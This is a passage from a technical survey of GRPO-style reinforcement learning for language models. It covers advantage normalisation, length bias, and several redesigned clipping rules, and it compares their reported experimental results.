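Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\ell_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ with $A_i$ as the advantage, and $D_{i,t}$ is the estimated KL divergence from the reference policy at that token. GRPO maximises the average of $L_i$ over all sampled responses. A developer can change the clip, the penalty or the normalisation without changing the other two. For example, *OR Else* keeps the group advantage and replaces the clipped loss. *Part I* (2025) points out that GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the normalisation does not rescale it.

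### The largest possible advantage

Leave out $\delta$ for now. The advantages in a group then sum to zero, and their squares sum to $G$. If one response has advantage $a$, the others must sum to $-a$. The squares of those others add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. So

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of +2.65, or $\sqrt{7}$, which is the maximum for a group of eight, and each failure gets −0.38. If four attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. The same bound applies to PPO's whitening, but with the batch size in place of the group size $G$, so PPO allows much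 larger outliers.

Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$. This makes the denominator slightly larger and lowers the maximum advantage to $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. With eight responses, a lone success then gets +2.47 instead of +2.65. The constant $\delta$ shrinks all advantages further, but the effect is noticeable only when $\sigma$ is not much larger than $\delta$.

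### Reward scale and noise

Adding ten to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore get advantages of −1 and +1, as they would with rewards of 0 and 1. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation in a group this size keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

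Like PPO's whitening, group normalisation makes it easier to switch between reward models, but it can also amplify small errors in the scores. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, even when they are equally good. Suppose it scores eight equally polite emails to the professor, and the scores differ only by random errors of about 0.01. Normalisation makes the advantages as large as if some emails were excellent and others rude, so the policy learns as strongly from the errors as it would from real differences in quality. A $\delta$ of 0.0001 hardly helps, since it leaves the advantages for rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 at ±0.98. A $\delta$ of 0.05 would shrink them to ±0.09 while leaving those for rewards of 0 and 1 at ±0.91, but the advantages would then depend on the scale of the rewards again.

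With binary rewards and eight responses, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so tiny differences cannot occur. But if a verifier wrongly accepts one of eight failed solutions, that solution gets the largest possible advantage.

Normalisation also changes the strength of the reference penalty relative to the reward. Dividing the reward term by $\sigma$, but not the penalty, has the same effect on their balance as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. For a prompt with a reward standard deviation of 0.005, the penalty is a hundred times weaker relative to the raw reward than for a prompt with 0.5. The penalty therefore restrains the policy least on prompts where the reward model gives all the responses almost the same score.

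### Groups with no variance

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, although the reference penalty still applies.

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the $G$ attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, leaving no variance in their rewards. With eight attempts, the chance is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no variance. The proportion of all-correct groups also tends to grow as the policy improves.

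DAPO handles this with *dynamic sampling*, which generates responses for extra prompts and discards the groups whose rewards are all equal. Generating the discarded responses still takes compute. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 192 seconds of generation per training step with DAPO, against 104 with GRPO. They instead trained a small separate model to predict how often the policy would solve each problem, and skipped problems with predicted success rates outside 20% to 80%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with verifier rewards, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 37.9% for GRPO, 39.8% for DAPO and 39.4% for the prediction method. GRPO and the prediction method each took about 530 GPU-hours, and DAPO took 905. DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO, so its gain does not come from dynamic sampling alone. On a 7-billion-parameter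 model, the prediction method scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO, depending on the training set.

Larger groups help little when the policy rarely solves a problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of twelve attempts contains a success only about 1% of the time. In *P2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems with a verifier, using groups of 6, 8 and 12. The average scores on six benchmarks were 54.8, 54.9 and 54.7. DAPO, which discards uniform groups, scored 51.6 in the same comparison, so discarding them does not reliably help either. The paper's own method rewrites the prompts of the hardest problems until the policy sometimes solves them, then trains the policy on those solutions under the original prompts. Its best version scored 63.0.

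### How much each prompt counts

With binary rewards, the update from one prompt has a simple form. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses be correct, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect ones. Substituting the two possible advantages into the weighted sum gives, as Bay and Yearick show,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

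This holds for the first step on a batch, before clipping matters, and ignores the division by length. Without the division by $\sigma$, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. For eight responses:

| Correct responses | GRPO advantages | Mean-only advantages | GRPO multiplier | Mean-only multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
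| 4 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.13, −0.88 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Bay and Yearick call the standard deviation the size of the update, which is exact only if the difference between the two average gradients has length one. In a language model, this length varies from prompt to prompt.

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier under both rules. Dividing by $\sigma$ reduces that multiplier from 2.3 times to 1.5 times the multiplier of a group with one success. GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than mean-only training does, but still less than it gives prompts of medium difficulty.

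With very large groups, this reweighting changes the objective from the average success probability $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 2% adds about four times as much to this objective as raising it from 50% to 51%. The effect is smaller with groups of practical size, because they usually contain no successes on the hardest problems.

### Dr. GRPO's objection

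Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this reweighting a *difficulty bias*. They argue that the gradient of average reward contains no division by a per-prompt standard deviation. Subtracting the group mean only multiplies the unbiased estimate of that gradient by the constant $(G-1)/G$, so it is harmless by the same standard.

They also object to the factor $1/|y_i|$. Take two wrong solutions with an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Each token of the short solution gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore reduces the probability of short wrong solutions faster than that of long ones, so the model's wrong solutions become longer. Among correct solutions, the same factor favours short ones.

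Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the advantage $r_i - \bar r$ and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems with a binary verifier and no reference penalty. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks, with similar accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

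Liu and colleagues found GRPO's division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Dividing by length can keep a few long responses from dominating the batch. Under Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, a 1,000-token response contributes ten times as many token terms as a 100-token one with the same advantage. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) gives a similar reason for normalising by length, that it reduces bias toward shorter or longer outputs. But the policy gradient weights a response's whole log-probability, so an update divided by length may be more even but no longer follows the gradient of the expected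 reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists several methods besides Dr. GRPO that drop the division.

### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards as a way of choosing step sizes. The safe step size depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the curvature of a prompt's success probability $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of its reward. Larger steps are therefore safe on prompts with low reward variance, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps on those prompts larger.

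To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three kinds of scaling. All three subtracted the group mean. One divided by the group's standard deviation, one by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and one by nothing. A verifier supplied the rewards, and each figure is the mean final accuracy of three training seeds:

| Scaling | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
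| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None (mean-only) | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. All three methods used the learning rate that worked best for mean-only training, so the choice of rate did not give the best-performing method an advantage.

On a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68% of its training problems, group normalisation, batch normalisation and mean-only training scored between 85.4% and 86.1%, with a spread of 0.6 points across seeds. Ge and colleagues explain that few problems still produced mixed groups and that these were of similar difficulty, so there was little left to reweight. With eight responses per group, group normalisation can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5. AdamW also cancels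 most of the effect of any constant factor common to all prompts, which makes batch normalisation and mean-only training hard to distinguish. In a run on harder problems, group normalisation ended about 6 points ahead of mean-only training on a held-out competition set, but that comparison used one seed and a small test set.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a different ordering for a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, again with a verifier. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two seeds, against 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. This difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, and the runs lasted only 80 steps. The three schemes in Ge and colleagues' experiments did not separate until after about 100 steps, so these results do not contradict theirs. Dr. GRPO also removes the length division, which Ge and colleagues left out of their comparison.

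On this evidence, the choice of standard deviation matters moderately for small models on problems of mixed difficulty and little elsewhere. None of these comparisons used a learned reward model or human preference data, where amplifying small score differences would matter most.

### Convergence and fixed points

Theoretical results on GRPO concern simplified versions of it. Ge and colleagues compare it with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. They bound how quickly the gradient of each prompt's success probability becomes small, which shows that training is settling but not that the policy is good. GRPO's bound equals REINFORCE's multiplied by

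$$C = \tfrac{5}{2} \times (\text{average standard deviation across prompts and steps}),$$

so it is tighter whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. In their 1.5-billion-parameter runs $C$ ended at 0.28 on the easy problems and 0.45 on the hard ones. The proof assumes one correct answer per question, exact gradients, fresh data at every step, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to a normalising term, and no overlap between the features of different prompts. The last assumption was nearly true at the start of training and became less so later.

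The variant IS-GRPO keeps the normalised steps without the difficulty bias. It picks each prompt with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides the update by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update follows the gradient of average accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, IS-GRPO scored 87.1%, one percentage point above mean-only training.

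*TIC-GRPO* (Pang, Luo and Jin, 2025) studies the mean-only advantage combined with GRPO's division by response length. Its bound on the average squared gradient contains a term proportional to the variance of response lengths. This term disappears only if the lengths become equal; more prompts, larger groups or longer training do not remove it. This supports the objection to length normalisation, though an upper bound cannot prove that training stops before the gradient reaches zero. Another term grows with the probability ratios that PPO's clip leaves uncapped when advantages are negative. The result assumes bounded rewards, smoothly changing log-probability gradients, plain gradient ascent and new responses at every step. In practice, GRPO often reuses a batch for several steps.

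Both analyses assume that a response's reward does not depend on the other responses in its group. Some developers break this assumption by adding a diversity bonus. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective. GRPO penalises a response for raising the others' rewards, when the true gradient would credit it. In a group of two, both responses receive the same diversity bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it.

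One experiment tested the predicted end points on a 9-billion-parameter model that answered four-option questions. The reward combined fixed quality scores with a computed diversity bonus. The formulas assume a finite set of answers and independent samples, and these runs used neither a reference penalty nor division by the standard deviation. In all twelve runs with an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from it by at most 0.018 in total. With two responses per prompt, GRPO trained the model to put all its probability on the best option, however large the diversity bonus. A second experiment rewarded the model for matching the distribution of human answers to opinion surveys. With two responses per prompt, GRPO moved the model toward the majority answer instead, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

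### Ratios and drift

The gradient weight can exceed the ceiling on the advantage in magnitude, because the objective multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio. At the ratio of 40 that Liu and Chen recorded, a token with an advantage of −2.65 would have a weight of about −106 before division by length. The ceiling also doesn't prevent the ratio from getting that high.

Normalisation does not limit accumulated drift either. Apart from the effect of $\delta$, the squared advantages in every group with any variance sum to $G$, so normalisation sets their typical size as well as their maximum. As a policy improves under a learned reward model, its responses to a prompt may receive increasingly similar scores. Advantages computed by subtracting only the mean would then shrink, and training would slow down. GRPO scales the remaining differences up to the same size in every batch, so the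 policy can keep moving away from the reference even when there is little reward left to gain.

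## How has clipping been changed for language models?

GRPO keeps PPO's clip, which was developed in experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. An Atari game offers at most 18 actions at each step, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, nearly all with a probability close to zero. Since 2025, several research groups have redesigned the clip to account for this difference. Some of their methods move the limit, and others change what happens to a token that has passed it.

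### Why a ratio is a poor measure of change

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that starts at 0.99 can fall to 0.80 and still receive a gradient, because the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 0.81, which is above the lower clipping limit of 0.8. The second change shifts about a hundred times as much probability as the first.

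*Total variation* measures such shifts directly. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, such as "the next token is a digit". For two next-token distributions it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac12 \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the total variation between the old and new distributions is at least 0.19, because it can't be smaller than the change in any one token's probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.012 and the others shrink in proportion, the total variation is 0.002.

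Total variation is also half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that PPO therefore checks only one sample from this average, which can be far from the average itself. For example, if the probability of a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the combined probability of all other tokens grows from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20. But the sampling policy picks the common token 99% of the time, and that token's ratio of 0.81 is unremarkable.

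Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 0.2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.01 gives it a ratio of 1.22, just outside PPO's interval. The same addition gives a token with probability 0.9 a ratio of only 1.02. When Qi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with a verifier, most of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15.

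The limit applies to each batch separately, so a rare token can still become common over many batches. But even if its probability grows by the full 20% in every batch, it takes 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50%, and the sampling policy has to keep producing the token in the meantime.

Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often partway through a training run on a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists contain digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the lists rank tokens by raw count. They also include "the", "in" and the comma, and any list of frequent tokens in mathematical text would look similar.

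### DAPO's interval and entropy collapse

DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups with equal rewards, also raises the upper limit. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives DAPO's usual settings as 0.2 on the lower side and 0.28 on the upper side, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.28. DAPO's developers call this Clip-Higher and use it against entropy collapse.

The two limits affect entropy in opposite directions. The upper limit stops good tokens from becoming more probable. Many of these tokens are rare, and raising a rare token's probability spreads the distribution more evenly, so blocking the rise keeps entropy lower. The lower limit stops bad tokens from becoming less probable, which keeps alternatives available. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the upper limit has the stronger effect when the interval is symmetric. Entropy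 then falls even if the rewards are random.

Their runs fit this account. In the first 50 steps of training a 3-billion-parameter model with the symmetric clip, tokens with a probability below 0.2 that hit the upper limit rose to 60% of all clipped tokens. Entropy dropped quickly over the same period and eventually settled around 0.02. With DAPO's interval, about half as many tokens hit a limit and entropy stayed much higher. This is a large effect for a small change, which lets a token of probability 0.01 rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012.

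DAPO also removes the reference penalty and averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so longer responses count for more, as they do under Dr. GRPO. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) object in *DCPO* that a long response with a small advantage can then outweigh a short one with a large advantage. Because DAPO's scores reflect these changes too, comparisons that change only the clipping interval are better evidence about the effect of clipping.

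### Limits that depend on the token's probability

A fixed clipping interval cannot suit both rare and common tokens. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.08, which could rise to about 0.48 in one batch only if $\varepsilon$ were 5. That limit would have no effect on a token at 0.8, since its probability cannot go above 1. PPO's upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio already has no effect on tokens that start above 0.83.

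DCPO (Dynamic Clipping Policy Optimization) bounds the change in the ratio multiplied by the token's new probability, $|(\rho - 1)\,\pi_\theta| \le \varepsilon$. If the token's old probability was $q$, its new probability is $\rho q$, and the condition becomes a quadratic in $\rho$. Yang and colleagues solve it to get

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{\max\!\big(1 - 4\varepsilon_{\text{low}}/q,\; 0\big)} \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1 + 4\varepsilon_{\text{high}}/q}.$$

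With $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 has an upper ratio limit of 5, so its probability can rise to 0.05. The upper limit grows without bound as tokens get rarer, so the method also caps the ratio at 10, an idea from dual-clip PPO. The lower limit is never below 0.5.

BandPO starts from a divergence and a radius $\delta$, and works out how far one token's probability $p$ could move while the whole distribution stays within that radius. The cheapest way for a token to gain probability is for all the others to shrink in the same proportion, so the problem reduces to an equation in one unknown. For total variation the answer is simply $p \pm \delta$, kept between 0 and 1. For the KL divergence, the new probability $p'$ solves

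$$p \log\frac{p}{p'} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p'} = \delta,$$

which needs a numerical solver or a table computed in advance. The equation has one solution above $p$ and one below it, and these are the two limits.

The rules give very different limits for the two tokens from the start of this section:

| Rule | A token at 0.01 can rise to | A token at 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.012 | 0.79 |
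| DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.79 |
| DCPO, both settings 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| BandPO, KL divergence, $\delta = 0.05$ | 0.078 | 0.92 |

At these settings, DCPO loosens the limit for both tokens, while BandPO loosens it for the rare token and tightens it for the common one. Neither guarantees that the policy as a whole stays close to the old policy, because both, like PPO's clip, apply only to the sampled token.

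Li and colleagues compared the rules inside GRPO on four models, with mathematics problems and a verifier. They repeated each experiment three times. The scores are average accuracies over three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem:

| Model | Symmetric clip | DAPO's interval | BandPO | BandPO, looser for common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
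| Qwen, 3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

BandPO scored highest on every model, but its lead over DAPO's interval was less than one point on two of them, and the results table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs. The symmetric clip scored low on the smallest model partly because training collapsed around step 340 in several runs. In the last column, high-probability tokens get DAPO's upper limit instead of BandPO's tighter one. This lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so part of BandPO's gain seems to come from its tighter limit on these tokens.

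The evidence for DCPO's clipping is harder to interpret because DCPO also changes the advantages. It blends each group's normalised reward with one computed from every response the policy has given to that prompt during training, so a group with equal rewards can still contribute to the update. On three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem and again with a verifier, DCPO averaged 45.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 41.6 for GRPO and 42.4 for DAPO. On Qwen2.5-14B it scored 39.0, against 38.9 for DAPO. Yang and colleagues also found that DCPO clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or DAPO, which can only come from its clipping limits or from smaller changes in the policy.

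### Masking by divergence

DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) replaces the ratio test with a threshold $\delta$ on the divergence $D$ between the sampling and current next-token distributions. It removes a token's gradient if $D$ exceeds $\delta$ and the update would push the ratio further from 1. Like PPO, it always keeps updates that move the ratio toward 1.

Computing $D$ over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use approximations. The simplest treats the distribution as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation then reduces to $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|$ for the sampled token. A second version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately. Both can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. For example, the two-outcome version gives zero if two unsampled tokens swap probabilities. The two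 versions performed about equally well in the paper's test on a 30-billion-parameter model.

In most of the large experiments, the total-variation version of DPPO used $\delta = 0.2$. With that threshold, DPPO stops pushing a bad token down only after it has lost more than 0.2 in probability, while PPO stops after a loss of 20% of the token's starting probability, which is never more than 0.2. This version is therefore at least as permissive as PPO on bad tokens. It would not have blocked the example that motivates the method, since the token at 0.99 can still fall to 0.79, as it can under PPO. Any gains must have come mainly from letting rare tokens move further. The KL version, with $\delta = 0.05$, is tighter than PPO on falling tokens that start above roughly 0.75.

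The theory behind the mask does not settle the threshold either. TRPO's bound becomes infinite when later rewards have no discount, as is usual for language models, so Qi and colleagues derive a replacement. For responses of at most $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than $\xi$ in absolute value,

$$J(\pi_\theta) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + L'(\theta) - 2\xi\, T(T-1) \Big(\max_s D_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big)^2,$$

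where $L'$ is the gain that the surrogate predicts. With 1,000 tokens and a largest total variation of 0.2, the subtracted term is about $80{,}000\,\xi$. Performance cannot change by more than $2\xi$. The paper's other bound uses the average divergence and grows only linearly with length, but at thresholds like these it guarantees nothing useful either. The bounds are a reason to measure divergence and say little about how much of it is safe.

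The experiments are more persuasive. The first was a stress test that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a verifier on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve these problems some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect training score. DPPO did, but the policy gradient with no limit on the ratio collapsed, as did CISPO, which the next part of this section describes.

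Next, the team trained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five configurations. The reward again came from a verifier, and the baselines were CISPO and GRPO with an upper limit of 1.27. DPPO trained stably in all five configurations and reached the best scores on competition problems. GRPO collapsed in one configuration and CISPO in another. The paper shows one learning curve per method in each configuration and does not state how many seeds each curve is based on.

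DPPO is also among the few methods here with results from a learned reward model. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO as the baseline. By step 150, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 and GRPO 36.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rates at that step were 80.9% for DPPO, 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the original model. DPPO's reward rose to 70.3 by step 450, but its later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, a case of reward over-optimisation. The mask made each update safer and faster, so the policy also took fewer steps to reach the point where the reward model became unreliable.

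### GSPO and the ratio of a whole response

Although the reward in reasoning tasks usually belongs to the whole response, clipping the ratio of the whole response is difficult because it is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the response has a ratio of $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7. Any fixed interval that suits short responses would exclude almost all long ones.

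Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) corrects for length by taking a root:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \rho_t\Big).$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it turns 2.7 back into 1.001. GSPO clips $s$ and gives every token in the response the same weight. Its clipping interval has to be much narrower than PPO's, because the average ratio over many tokens stays close to 1.

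GSPO's averaging keeps a single token from dominating the update, as it can in PPO, but it also makes $s$ insensitive to large changes in single tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 40 and the rest stay at 1, $s$ is only 1.004. With a negative advantage, PPO would give that token 40 times the weight of the others, while GSPO would weight them all equally. When $s$ does cross the limit, the whole response loses its gradient, including tokens whose probability has hardly changed.

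Yang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with a verifier, using GSPO as a baseline. GSPO clipped more than 11% of tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and more than 15% on Qwen2.5-14B, far more than the methods that clip token by token. They regard this as wasteful. But on the 7B model, GSPO averaged 43.3 over 32 attempts per problem, better than GRPO (41.6) and DAPO (42.4). On the 14B model it scored 33.5, slightly above GRPO (31.3) and well below DAPO (38.9). With only one score per model and method, these results do not show which kind of ratio is better or whether GSPO is more stable.

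### What happens beyond the limit

CISPO, GPPO and CFPO all keep some gradient for tokens that have passed the limit, but the size and even the direction of that gradient differ between methods.

The developers of the MiniMax-M1 model introduced CISPO in 2025. It caps the ratio but treats the capped value as a fixed number that multiplies the ordinary policy gradient. With a cap $C$, the weight on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is

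$$\min(\rho_t,\, C)\, A_t.$$

Tokens beyond the cap keep contributing at a constant strength, so nothing in the objective stops the policy from moving further.

GPPO (Gradient-Preserving Clipping Policy Optimization), by Su and colleagues, stays closer to PPO. It changes the gradient of PPO's objective but not its value. It multiplies the endpoint of the clipping interval by $\rho_t$ divided by a copy of $\rho_t$ that is treated as a constant during differentiation. This factor always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient. A good token with $\rho_t$ above the upper limit gets the weight $(1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_t$, a bad token with $\rho_t$ below the lower limit gets $(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{low}})A_t$, and all other tokens keep their PPO weights.

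CFPO (Clipping-Free Policy Optimization) has no interval at all. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, adapted it from an earlier method for simulated control. Each token contributes

$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

The quadratic penalty grows as the ratio leaves 1, and the expression reaches its maximum at $1 + \varepsilon$ for a good token and $1 - \varepsilon$ for a bad one. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

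$$\rho_t\Big(A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)\Big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ everywhere, a cap of 1.2 for CISPO, and advantages of +1 for the good token and −1 for the bad one, the weights are:

| Rule | Good token, ratio 1.5 | Bad token, ratio 1.5 | Bad token, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| CISPO | 1.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| GPPO | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| CFPO | −2.25 | −5.25 | +0.75 |

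For the good token with a ratio of 1.5, PPO stops raising the probability, CISPO and GPPO keep raising it, and CFPO lowers it. DPPO with $\delta = 0.2$ would give this token a weight of 1.5 if its probability had gone from 0.01 to 0.015, and 0 if it had gone from 0.6 to 0.9. CFPO would pull back equally hard in both cases, so it doesn't address the problem of rare tokens.

The middle column shows the case dual-clip PPO was meant to fix, in which a bad token has a high ratio and PPO sets no limit on its weight. CISPO limits the weight because its cap applies to bad tokens too, but GPPO does not. Under CFPO the weight grows faster than under PPO, with the square of the ratio. At a ratio of 40, a bad token has a weight of −40 under PPO and −7,840 under CFPO. CFPO relies on its penalty to keep ratios far below 40.

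### How stable are these alternatives?

The results for CISPO conflict. Su and colleagues compared it with GPPO and with GRPO using DAPO's interval. They started all three from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which they had already fine-tuned on long worked solutions, and trained it on mathematics with a verifier. All three methods trained stably. Both CISPO and GPPO beat GRPO on competition problems, and GPPO's scores were higher and steadier than CISPO's. Su and colleagues reported these results as single learning curves.

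In the DPPO experiments, CISPO had a cap of 3 in the stress test and 5 in the larger runs. It collapsed in the stress test. It also collapsed suddenly and completely in one configuration of the 30-billion-parameter base model, and declined more gradually on Qwen3-8B-Base. Qi and colleagues chose a low numerical precision for the stress test to expose instability. Low precision increases the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the policy, which is a separate source of large ratios. The starting models differed as well. CISPO can train stably under favourable conditions, but it offers little protection when something else drives the ratios away from 1.

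CFPO has been tested in a much larger set of runs. Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 models on the MATH problems with a verifier, half with CFPO and half with GRPO. They used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and varied the number of passes over each batch, with one run per configuration. GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. CFPO remained stable at 8 passes, but at 16 it broke down on the 1.5B and 7B base models, though not on the 3B one. Where both methods were stable, they reached similar accuracy on competition-style problems, but CFPO did worse on the simpler GSM8K problems with two of the base models. CFPO's reward also rose more slowly at first.

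The same paper includes an experiment with a learned reward model. The policy was a fine-tuned Llama3-8B, and the baseline was a clipped objective with RLOO advantages, which compare each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Measure | Before | Clipped | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
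| IFEval, following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The clipped run learned to write longer answers, which raised its raw win rate, while CFPO's answers stayed about the same length. CFPO also lost less of the original model's ability. But Çağatan and colleagues kept the software's default learning rate and other settings, which were meant for the clipped method. CFPO's objective restrains the policy update even when the ratio is inside the usual interval. For example, at a ratio of 1.1, CFPO gives a good token half the weight that PPO would. The clipped method might have shown the same benefits with a lower learning rate, but the experiment did not test this.

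### Do rare tokens help or harm?

Several of these methods are based on the claim that clipping discards useful information. Su and colleagues argue that the policy is often trying a new line of reasoning at tokens beyond the upper limit, and that clipping bad tokens at the lower limit forces it to repeat mistakes before it can unlearn them. Others attribute instability to the signals that clipping fails to remove. Liu and Chen, whose all-quadrant rule clips more tokens than PPO does, attribute GRPO's problems to a few extreme ratios. Li and colleagues cite a report that Clip-Higher only delays problems and that performance often collapses later.

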